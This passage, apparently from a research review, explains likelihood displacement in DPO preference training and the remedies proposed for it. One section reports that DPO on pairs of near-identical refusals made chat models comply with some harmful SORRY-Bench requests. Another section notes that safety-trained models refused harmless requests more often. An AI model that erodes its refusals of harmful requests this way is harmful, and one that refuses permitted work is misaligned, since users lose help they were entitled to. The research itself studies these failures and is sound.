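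In OLMo-1B, the rise in "Yes" was temporary, and the probability later moved to other spellings of "No". Five steps of training to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight runs. By step 25, the probability had moved to "no" with a leading space, which had gained 0.90. By step 100, it was split between the lower-case and capitalized forms with a leading space. With IPO, at a tenth of the learning rate, the same thing happened more slowly, and "Yes" was still up by 0.50 at step 25.

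The evidence for the other two catastrophic cases is weaker. In Gemma-2B, "Yeah" was among the tokens that gained the most probability at step five in one run of ten. In Llama-3-8B, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the top gainers in one run of five. In four of the six settings, the preferred token finished above its starting probability, so no displacement had occurred by then under the before-and-after definition. The early steps may still be the ones that matter, because ordinary preference training shows the model each pair only once or a few times.

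The effect also occurred without the SFT stage, though the details changed. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and no opposite token gained notably. In Gemma-2B, however, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most at step five in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40.

### Why "Yes" gains

After reading a prompt, a model has condensed it into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_z$ of the same length. The inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, is the token's logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates all the logits and divides by their sum. That sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities, so

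$$\ln \frac{\pi(\text{No})}{\pi(\text{Never})} = \langle W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}},\, h \rangle$$

The preference loss falls as this quantity grows, and the direction in which $h$ can move to increase it fastest is $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the logit of any token $z$ by

$$\eta\, \langle W_z,\, W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} \rangle$$

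Training raises the logit of any token whose output vector aligns with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", regardless of the token's meaning. The more similar those two vectors are, the less the logit of "No" rises, and it can even fall.

Output vectors tend to encode meaning. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes whatever the two have in common, presumably including that both are negative answers. The remainder can point in a direction that has little to do with "No". Razin and colleagues divided the remainder into a part along the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was longer in all six settings. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14. This helps explain how probability reaches unrelated tokens, but it doesn't predict how much probability the preferred token loses. The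 lengths in OLMo-1B were much closer, at 1.62 and 2.26, yet the probability of "No" fell much further in that model.

A made-up example with a hidden state of one number shows the whole process. Let the logits be

$$\text{No} = 2 - h, \qquad \text{Never} = -2h, \qquad \text{Yes} = h$$

The output vectors of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are then −1, −2 and 1, and "No" has a constant bonus of 2. The output vector of "No" minus that of "Never" is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training increases $h$. The output vector of "Yes" points in the same direction as this difference.

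| $h$ | Log gap, No minus Never | DPO loss at $\beta = 1$ | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" doubles and the loss drops by more than 80%, but the model says "Yes" 88% of the time. Relative to the logit of "No", each unit increase in $h$ lowers the logit of "Never" by one and raises the logit of "Yes" by two. The log-probability of "No" therefore changes at a rate of $\pi(\text{Never}) - 2\pi(\text{Yes})$. This rate is −0.11 at the start and −1.76 at $h = 2$, so the log-probability of "No" falls faster as "Yes" becomes more likely.

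Training also changes the output vectors, which the example leaves out. It adds a multiple of $h$ to the vector of "No" and subtracts the same amount from that of "Never", which always helps "No". Razin and colleagues prove that if training changes only the output vectors and the hidden state stays fixed, the preferred token's probability never falls. They conclude that the squeezing effect, a rival explanation derived for a fixed hidden state, can't fully account for displacement.

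If the output vectors in the example train at the same rate as $h$, the probability of "No" drops from 0.79 to 0.49 and then recovers, reaching 0.88 when $h$ is about 3.5. This temporary drop resembles the brief rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B. Whether training gets past the dip depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the pair's gradient weight has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.009 by the lowest point, so progress nearly stops there, whereas at $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still 0.38.

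Training on other prompts in the dataset can lower the probability of "No" further. Suppose "No" is the preferred answer to one prompt, and the model is also trained to prefer "Yes" over "Sure" on a second prompt. Training on the second pair raises "Yes" and lowers "Sure" on the first prompt too, as long as the hidden states of the two prompts have a positive inner product. If "Yes" was already more likely than "Sure" on the first prompt, this lowers the probability of "No", even though the two pairs don't contradict each other. The inner products were positive for all the Persona prompts in all three models.

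### A similarity score for whole responses

In a longer response, each token has its own hidden state, computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. All positions use the same output vectors. When training makes a token of the dispreferred response less likely, it shifts these vectors along the hidden state at that position. This changes the logits at every position of the preferred response that has a similar hidden state.

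Razin and colleagues derive how fast the log-probability of the preferred response changes at any moment of training. Their formula contains the terms from the one-token case, which now concern only the first token, plus inner products between hidden states. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. When the coefficients are positive, similarity between the hidden states of the two responses pushes the preferred response's log-probability down, and similarity among the hidden states at different positions of the preferred response pushes it up.

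On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred response, and $h^l_{k'}$ is the hidden state from which it predicts token $k'$ of the dispreferred one. The score is the inner product of the two responses' summed hidden states, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A higher score means that the responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that the preferred response's likelihood falls more.

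For example, suppose the hidden states of a preferred response add up to (3, 1), which has squared norm 10. A dispreferred response with the sum (3, 0) gives a score of 9 − 10 = −1, and a less similar one with the sum (0, 3) gives 3 − 10 = −7. If the dispreferred response with the sum (3, 0) were twice as long, with hidden states of the same kind, its sum would be (6, 0) and the score would rise to 18 − 10 = 8. Length matters this much because the hidden states of different responses nearly always have positive inner products, in over 99% of cases for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. A second version of the score removes most of this effect by using averages instead of sums, so doubling the length in this example would leave the score unchanged.

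The theory makes a large simplification by treating the hidden state for every sequence of tokens as a free parameter that training can change independently. In a real network, the same weights produce all the hidden states, so changing one changes the others. The analysis also assumes vanishingly small training steps, and the score does not account for the opposite sign of nearly a third of the coefficients. The derivation makes the score plausible, but only experiments can show whether it works.

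The score also doesn't capture the mechanism behind the "Yes" example. Two one-token answers to the same prompt have the same hidden state, so their score is zero, whether the pair is "No" over "Never" or "Yes" over "No". The two pairs produce different results because their output vectors differ, and the formula doesn't include those vectors.

### Sorting a dataset by the score

To test the score, Razin and colleagues computed it for 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback. They selected five groups of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and those with the highest scores. They trained a fresh copy of each model on each group with DPO, making one pass in batches of 32, which is only 16 updates. They then measured the change in the average log-probability of the group's preferred responses.

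Ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses in the highest-scoring group lost a lot of probability, and those in the lowest-scoring group gained some. The pattern also held on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

Two simpler measures failed to predict displacement. Earlier work had linked it to a small edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. But when Razin and colleagues sorted the pairs by edit distance divided by length, preferred responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few decreases were small. The inner product of the two responses' final hidden states did no better. Two texts can share few words and still put the model in similar states. For example, one high-scoring pair for OLMo-1B consists of two differently worded six-week workout plans.

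The test used the version of the score that depends on length, so part of the score's success may come from length. The dispreferred response is often the longer one in high-scoring pairs and the shorter one in low-scoring pairs. The comparison did not include a ranking by the difference in length, which would have shown how much length contributed.

### Refusal training that made models refuse less

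Two refusals of the same request are like a longer version of "No" and "Never". Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on such pairs to try to make them refuse more harmful requests. Both models already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. After removing a few, the researchers trained on 85% of the remaining 435, or about 370.

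Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it was the preferred response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the preferred one. Because the models were already cautious, both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

One pass of DPO over these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The log-probability of the preferred responses also fell, and the models now complied with some requests for which they had originally written two refusals. Refusal was the only aim of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the drop in refusals.

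The loss partly explains this. If two refusals open with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out of the margin. The loss then does nothing to keep the shared opening likely, and updates that separate the rest of the two texts can make that opening less likely.

Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the drop in refusals wasn't due to how the reward model scored them. But a lower learning rate might have made the drop smaller. Of five rates, Razin and colleagues chose the largest that still left the loss below its starting value. This rate was 50 times the one used in the one-token and percentile experiments.

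The experiment also shows a drawback of training on a model's own responses. If a model nearly always refuses, two responses sampled from it will probably both be refusals.

### The remedies compared

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. Of those applied to the models' own pairs, the most effective was to keep only the 5% with the lowest length-normalized scores. After training on these pairs, both models refused more often than before DPO. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have high scores, so the filter favoured pairs with one of each.

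The filter kept 5% of the 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one batch of 32. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rates fell as they had on the full dataset. Razin and colleagues don't compare the filter with a random 5% of the pairs, so some of the protection could come from training less. That can't be the whole explanation, because the refusal rates rose with the filter. Refusal rates still fell when the models trained only on pairs with two compliant responses, which made up less than 30% of the data. It would have been more useful to compare the filter with keeping every pair that has one refusal and one compliant response, since the judge's labels already identify those pairs without any hidden states.

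Another remedy added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. This prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Keeping the probability of preferred responses steady doesn't protect behaviour outside the pairs. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with such a term, and the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed almost flat. Accuracy still fell by 30 points on one task outside the pairs, though it hardly changed on another.

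The last remedy replaced the models' own pairs with "gold" pairs written by various other models, in which people had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as compliance. DPO on the gold pairs raised the probability of the preferred responses, and the refusal rates did not drop. These runs used a fifth of the learning rate used for the original pairs, so the comparison isn't exact. But the result agrees with the filtering experiment, where the two responses in a pair also differed in the behaviour that the training was meant to change.

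### Beyond refusals

DPO and its relatives have improved many models at following general instructions, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement in that setting is often benign and needs no remedy. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily move to another. But in mathematics only a few responses are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES would help with general instructions.

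Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. Filtering did not improve the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| All pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| 90% of pairs after CHES filtering | 8.1% | 13.9% |
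| 50% of pairs after CHES filtering | 6.2% | 11.9% |

The standard error of the raw win rate for plain DPO was 1.3 points, so the loss from removing a tenth of the pairs may be noise. The loss from removing half looks real, but it could come from the smaller dataset rather than the choice of pairs, since there was no random half for comparison. The plain DPO model was also a public release from another group, so its training may have differed in other ways. Even so, the result fits the view that displacement is mostly benign here. If similar pairs do little harm, discarding them only wastes data. Computing the scores took 50 minutes on eight GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

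In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) also object mainly to the waste of data. They argue that a pair unsuitable for the DPO loss can still contain usable information about which response is better. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one. It then combines these yes-or-no results into an update. They apply it to pairs whose two responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, which is a different criterion from CHES.

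Pang and colleagues also keep the difficult pairs, which they define as pairs with nearly equal quality ratings. They train on the easier pairs with DPO, then run SFT on only the preferred responses from the difficult pairs. This raised the length-controlled win rate to 14.4%, though the score on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. Nearly equal ratings are a poor indicator of similarity between responses. When Pang and colleagues measured similarity with a separate embedding model, pairs with close ratings tended to be less similar than pairs with a clear winner.

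Safety training doesn't always have the effect it had on SORRY-Bench. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained the base versions of eight model families with ordinary SFT, then with DPO on PKU-Safe-RLHF, an existing dataset of safety preferences. In Gemma-2, the model whose likelihoods they plot, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell markedly. Yet across all the models, DPO was among the most effective methods at preventing harmful output on four benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench. However, the models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. These models had no earlier safety training, and the preference pairs were not their own samples, so pairs of near-identical refusals were probably much rarer than in the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

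## Where the lost probability goes in full-length responses

Razin and colleagues could list every token that gained probability when answers were one token long. Such a list is impossible for full-length responses, and each response has almost no probability to lose. A drop in one response's probability therefore affects the generated text only if many similar responses also become less likely.

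Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed that the lost probability collects on whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities.

### The arithmetic of pushing a token down

Suppose the next token can be A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that pushes down D changes the logits $z$ as follows:

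$$z_i \to z_i + \eta\,p_i \;\;\text{for A, B and C}, \qquad z_D \to z_D - \eta\,(1-p_D)$$

The logit of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability. With $\eta = 5$, the logits of A, B and C rise by 3.5, 1.0 and 0.45, and D's falls by 4.95. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 23.18, 0.544, 0.141 and 0.00007. Dividing these by their sum, 23.87, gives the third column of the table. The last two columns show the same calculation for two other updates.

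| Token | Before | D pushed down | A pushed down | D pushed down, B pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |

D's probability could fall by only 0.01, but A's rises by 0.27, and nearly all of that comes from B and C. No label marked A as good or B and C as bad.

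A step of 5 is large, but a very small step would change the probabilities in the same directions. With a very small step, a token other than the suppressed one gains only if its probability exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities minus the suppressed token's probability. When D is suppressed, this threshold is 0.528, and only A is above it. When A is suppressed, the threshold is negative, so all the other tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland prove that the suppressed token always falls and that the most likely of the others always rises. Whether the rest rise or fall depends on how peaked the distribution is and how unlikely the suppressed token was.

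Dispreferred responses written by people or other models are likely to contain tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. The push on such a token doesn't fade as its probability falls, because $1 - p_D$ approaches 1. Only the pair's shrinking weight in the DPO loss reduces the push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, argues that this weighting is often too weak for "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the same framework to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method.

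DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which limits where squeezing can occur. When both responses have the same preceding text, the terms proportional to $p_i$ cancel. If B is the preferred token and D the dispreferred one, B's logit rises by 5, D's falls by 5, and B ends with a probability of 0.97. The simple softmax calculation therefore predicts no squeezing at the first token where two responses differ, which is why the "No" and "Never" case needed an explanation based on output vectors. Squeezing applies at later positions, where the preceding texts differ, and it affects the preferred response only through the weights that all contexts share. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work.

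### Tracking preferred responses, paraphrases and greedy tokens

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models, all released in 2023 or early 2024, on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they prepared up to 14 kinds of response, which they scored every 25 updates by teacher forcing. These included the original pair, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both responses, answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and shuffled words.

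During SFT, the probability of the preferred responses rose steadily. During DPO, the probability of nearly every tracked response fell. The dispreferred responses fell fastest, followed by their paraphrases, then the paraphrases of the preferred responses. The preferred responses fell most slowly, in some runs after a brief rise. The model never trained on the paraphrases, so their fall indicates that DPO also lowered the probability of similar answers, which the scores of the original pair alone couldn't show.

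Ren and Sutherland found that the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token rose during DPO. They measured it at each position of the preferred response, given that response's own preceding words, and the sum over all positions rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from about −130 to −90.

Ren and Sutherland conclude that they have found the missing probability. Their result shows that the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated, as squeezing predicts. But each top-ranked token continues the preferred text up to that point, not the top-ranked tokens before it, so in sequence they don't form a response and may not even make a sentence. Greedy decoding from the prompt would soon leave the preferred text and reach contexts that this measurement doesn't cover.

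Changing the SFT stage gives more direct evidence. If squeezing comes from pushing down improbable responses, making the dispreferred responses more probable before DPO should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both responses in each pair, then the usual DPO. The log-probabilities of the other responses fell more slowly, and those of the top-ranked tokens rose less.

They also compared text from Qwen1.5-1.8B on 1,000 held-out prompts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model with the extended SFT to the one with ordinary SFT.

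| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model with extended SFT was slightly worse before DPO but better after it, so the extra SFT data alone doesn't explain the gain. The size of the gain depends heavily on the judge, and 52% is within about one standard error of a tie.

Both models sometimes wrote answers that repeated the same phrase over and over, as a model with overconfident predictions might. Ren and Sutherland say these answers were less common after the extended SFT, but they give no count. The judged comparison left out these answers, which are the failures that squeezing is supposed to cause. It kept almost all of the 1,000 prompts, so such answers were probably rare. Even with ordinary SFT, the judges preferred the model after four epochs of DPO to the same model before DPO in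 64% to 67% of cases. Its text had improved overall, although it assigned less probability to the preferred responses.

### Why the average log-ratio has to fall

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a paper mainly about reading DPO's token probabilities as estimates of future reward, argue that falling likelihoods are to be expected. Their argument starts from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

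The left side is the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and must be below zero once the trained model differs from the reference model. (This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's.)

Extending this result to preferred responses depends on how people train the reference model. They commonly run SFT on the preferred responses alone. If those responses can then be treated as samples from the reference model, their average implicit reward must fall too.

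That "if" carries the whole argument. An SFT model only approximates the distribution of its training responses, and those are a finite sample. One more epoch of SFT would change the model, and the identity would still hold for fresh draws from the reference model, yet the training responses would probably become more likely. The identity also says nothing about any single response. In the worked example from the first section, the reference model gave the preferred response, the dispreferred response and everything else probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, and one of the trained models gave them 0.657, 0.066 and 0.277. The average log-ratio is

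$$0.30 \times 0.78 + 0.30 \times (-1.51) + 0.40 \times (-0.37) = -0.37$$

It is negative, as it must be, although the preferred response has more than doubled in probability.

Pairs sampled from the reference model don't satisfy the condition either. Taken together, the two responses are fair draws from that model, so their average log-probability has to fall. But the preferred response is selected as the better of the two, so its log-probability can rise as long as that of the dispreferred response falls by more.

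Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries. When they ran SFT first, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. When they skipped SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the preferred responses stayed above zero. This fits their account, but SFT on the preferred responses can't be the only cause of displacement, since Razin and colleagues saw preferred answers lose probability even without an SFT stage.

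The identity holds for any change to a model, including RLHF and adding random noise to its weights, so it doesn't determine where the probability went or whether the text got worse.

### Measuring the total probability of a pair

In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues tracked the summed probability of the preferred and dispreferred responses. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, an extreme setting chosen to make the dynamics visible. Under DPO, the log of this sum fell steadily, and they conclude that probability moved to responses outside the data.

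Any probability that two long responses lose must go to other responses, since all the probabilities add up to 1, but the amount they can lose is negligible. Cho and colleagues suggest that similar responses probably became less likely too, which would matter more, but the sum doesn't measure that drop. They could observe every possible response only in a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, where DPO failed to suppress some of the responses that no label covered.

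They tested generated text in separate runs with more ordinary settings. On IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions, the 0.5B model scored 23.0 after SFT, 25.3 after DPO, and 27.2 after a variant of DPO that limits the influence of the dispreferred response. Each score comes from a single run, so the differences are uncertain, but they give no sign that the answers were worse after DPO than after SFT.

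### The theorem about the most likely response

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, try to prove where the probability goes. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. After one small DPO step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l \quad \text{(preferred)}, \qquad g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2 \quad \text{(dispreferred)}$$

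For example, if $g_w = (2, 1)$ and $g_l = (4, 0)$, the changes are 5 − 8 = −3 for the preferred response and 8 − 16 = −8 for the dispreferred one. Both responses lose probability, but the margin between them grows. The same calculation applies to responses of any length.

According to their second theorem, when the preferred response falls in this way, its lost probability goes mainly to $y^*$, the model's most likely response. The theorem's condition doesn't guarantee this, because it involves only the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses. Suppose four responses have probabilities of 0.50 for the most likely one, 0.10 for the preferred one, 0.10 for the dispreferred one and 0.30 for another. The model has a single adjustable weight, and raising it by 1 changes their logits by 0, 0, −1 and 2. DPO raises this weight because that widens the margin between the preferred and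 dispreferred responses. After an increase of 1, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.78. Both the preferred response and the one that was most likely have lost probability to the fourth response, which started as the second most likely.

The experiment that accompanies the theorem uses a single prompt, "11 × 12 = ?". Jian and colleagues sampled 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They used the five most likely correct responses as preferred and five incorrect ones as dispreferred, and left $y^*$ out of the data. During DPO, the preferred responses and $y^*$ became more likely, while the dispreferred responses became less likely.

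So a response without a label gained probability, as squeezing predicts. But the preferred responses also gained probability, so this isn't a case of displacement. Jian and colleagues don't say whether $y^*$ was a wrong answer, and they tracked only log-probabilities during training. If $y^*$ was already the greedy output, a further rise in its probability wouldn't change that output, though sampling would return it more often.

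### Weakening the push on improbable responses

If pushing down improbable responses causes the damage, weakening that push should prevent it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the dispreferred response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model gives the dispreferred response's tokens. At $s = 0.20$ the gate is 0.99 and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. At 0.10 it is 0.5, and at 0.05 it is 0.08. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities in place of the mean and never lets the gate fall below 0.44.

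The table shows average changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. DPO-Shift is an existing method that weakens the dispreferred term equally in all pairs.

| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO after SFT on both responses | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| Gated DPO, mean | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |
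| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +1.3 | −7.6 | −3.9 |

Under plain DPO, the log-probability of the top-ranked tokens also rose, by 5.9. With either gate, the preferred responses became slightly more likely. Extending the SFT stage, the remedy Ren and Sutherland proposed, didn't stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely here.

The fall in unrelated text is hard to count as damage because this group includes shuffled words and answers to other questions. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a later test that Mouiche and Bahi describe as having the same training budget, the preferred responses fell by only 4.8 under DPO and rose by 3.5 with the first gate. Displacement also doesn't always occur. With LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, plain DPO left the preferred responses almost unchanged on HH-RLHF and raised them by 1.1 on UltraFeedback.

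The gate also shrinks the margin inside the loss, so the pair keeps more weight in the gradient, as Mouiche and Bahi themselves describe. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response is at its reference probability, the dispreferred one has fallen by 30 nats, and the gate is 0.076. Under DPO, the margin is 3, and the upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the dispreferred one both have a weight of 0.047. With the gate, the margin is 0.23. The weight of the downward push falls only to 0.034, but that of the upward push rises to 0.44, more than nine times its value under DPO. The recovery of preferred responses could therefore come largely from the stronger upward push, so the experiment doesn't isolate squeezing. DPO-Shift doesn't isolate it either, because it barely reduced the fall of the dispreferred responses.

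Mouiche and Bahi tested the generated text by asking GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 which of two answers to each of 30 prompts was closer in meaning to a reference answer. Across 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate, the gated version won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons. With 30 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the combinations share the same prompts, so their results aren't independent. The reported win rates also don't match the described procedure, because judging 30 prompts twice without ties would give multiples of 1/60, and neither 52.0% nor 68.7% is one.

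The answers from Pythia-410M and LLaMA-7B often fell into repetition loops with or without the gate, which Mouiche and Bahi attribute to the small amount of training. Asked to describe the sea from the beach, a DPO model wrote that it was "flat" and repeated the word more than 50 times. The gated model instead explained how to photograph a piece of paper and turn the picture into a 3D model, then also began to loop. GPT-5.4 chose the DPO answer over the gated model's.

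## Does keeping preferred responses likely improve the output?

If preference training lowers the probability of preferred responses, the natural remedy is to add a loss term that penalizes the drop. Large developers already use such a term. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models trained with one. But making preferred responses in the training data more likely doesn't guarantee that the model will generate better text, and the evidence differs between open-ended chat and tasks with few correct answers.

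### Four changes to the loss

The simplest change, already familiar from the refusal experiment, adds an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the DPO loss.

Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the reward margin only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model, and the penalty is proportional to the fall in log-probability. Pal and colleagues had analysed pairs of responses that differ by only a few tokens, such as two solutions to a sum with one digit changed. An update that makes one response in such a pair less likely will usually make the other less likely too.

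Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead weaken the push on the dispreferred response. They multiply its implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - f\, s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, penalize any change in the two responses' combined probability, up or down:

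$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

The bar denotes length normalization, which replaces a response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. These means don't sum to 1 over all responses, so for long texts the penalty stabilizes per-token averages but doesn't conserve probability.

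The background section compared two trained models with the same DPO loss. The first assigned a probability of 0.10 to the preferred response, 0.01 to the dispreferred response and 0.89 to all other text, while the second assigned 0.657, 0.066 and 0.277. The table shows how each change to the loss distinguishes the two models if we treat every response as one token.

| Loss, with $\beta = 1$ | Before training | Preferred response at 0.10 | Preferred response at 0.657 |
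|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With SFT term, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 2 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| With normalization penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.69 | 2.97 | 0.13 |

All four now favour the model that kept the preferred response likely. But under the first three, displacement still lowers the loss from its starting value at these settings.

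By the win rates in the background section, the favoured model does better than the other model if the text outside the pair is worse than both responses, and does worse if that text is better than both. None of the four terms depends on the quality of that text.

### Balancing the two pushes

In a real network the responses share weights, so the effect of these terms also depends on how the two gradients interact. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, describe any such loss by two numbers, the strength $a$ with which it pushes the preferred response up and the strength $b$ with which it pushes the dispreferred one down. After a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

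$$a\,\|g_w\|^2 - b\; g_w \cdot g_l \quad \text{and} \quad a\; g_w \cdot g_l - b\,\|g_l\|^2$$

DPO always has $a = b$. DPO-Shift has $b = fa$. With the gradients from the previous section's example, $g_w = (2, 1)$ and $g_l = (4, 0)$, and with $a = 1$, the changes are:

| $f$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | −3 | −8 | +5 |
| 0.55 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.40 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +0.2 |

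The likelihood of the preferred response rises while that of the dispreferred one falls only if $a/b$ is between 1.6 and 2. Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. It narrows as the two gradients become more parallel, so when the responses are nearly identical, only a small range of $a/b$ separates both likelihoods falling from both rising.

Yang and colleagues derive the trade-off in the last column for a single step of DPO-Shift: the preferred response gains likelihood, but the margin grows more slowly. Using Llama 3 8B after SFT and the UltraFeedback test set, they found that the conditions for the likelihood gain held in 71% of pairs and those for the slower margin growth in 82%. They therefore recommend an $f$ close to 1. They report that DPO-Shift scored better than DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations graded by a model, and in their own win-rate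 test. In the Pythia-410M experiment described earlier, however, DPO-Shift barely slowed the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses.

### The best checkpoints lie in the middle

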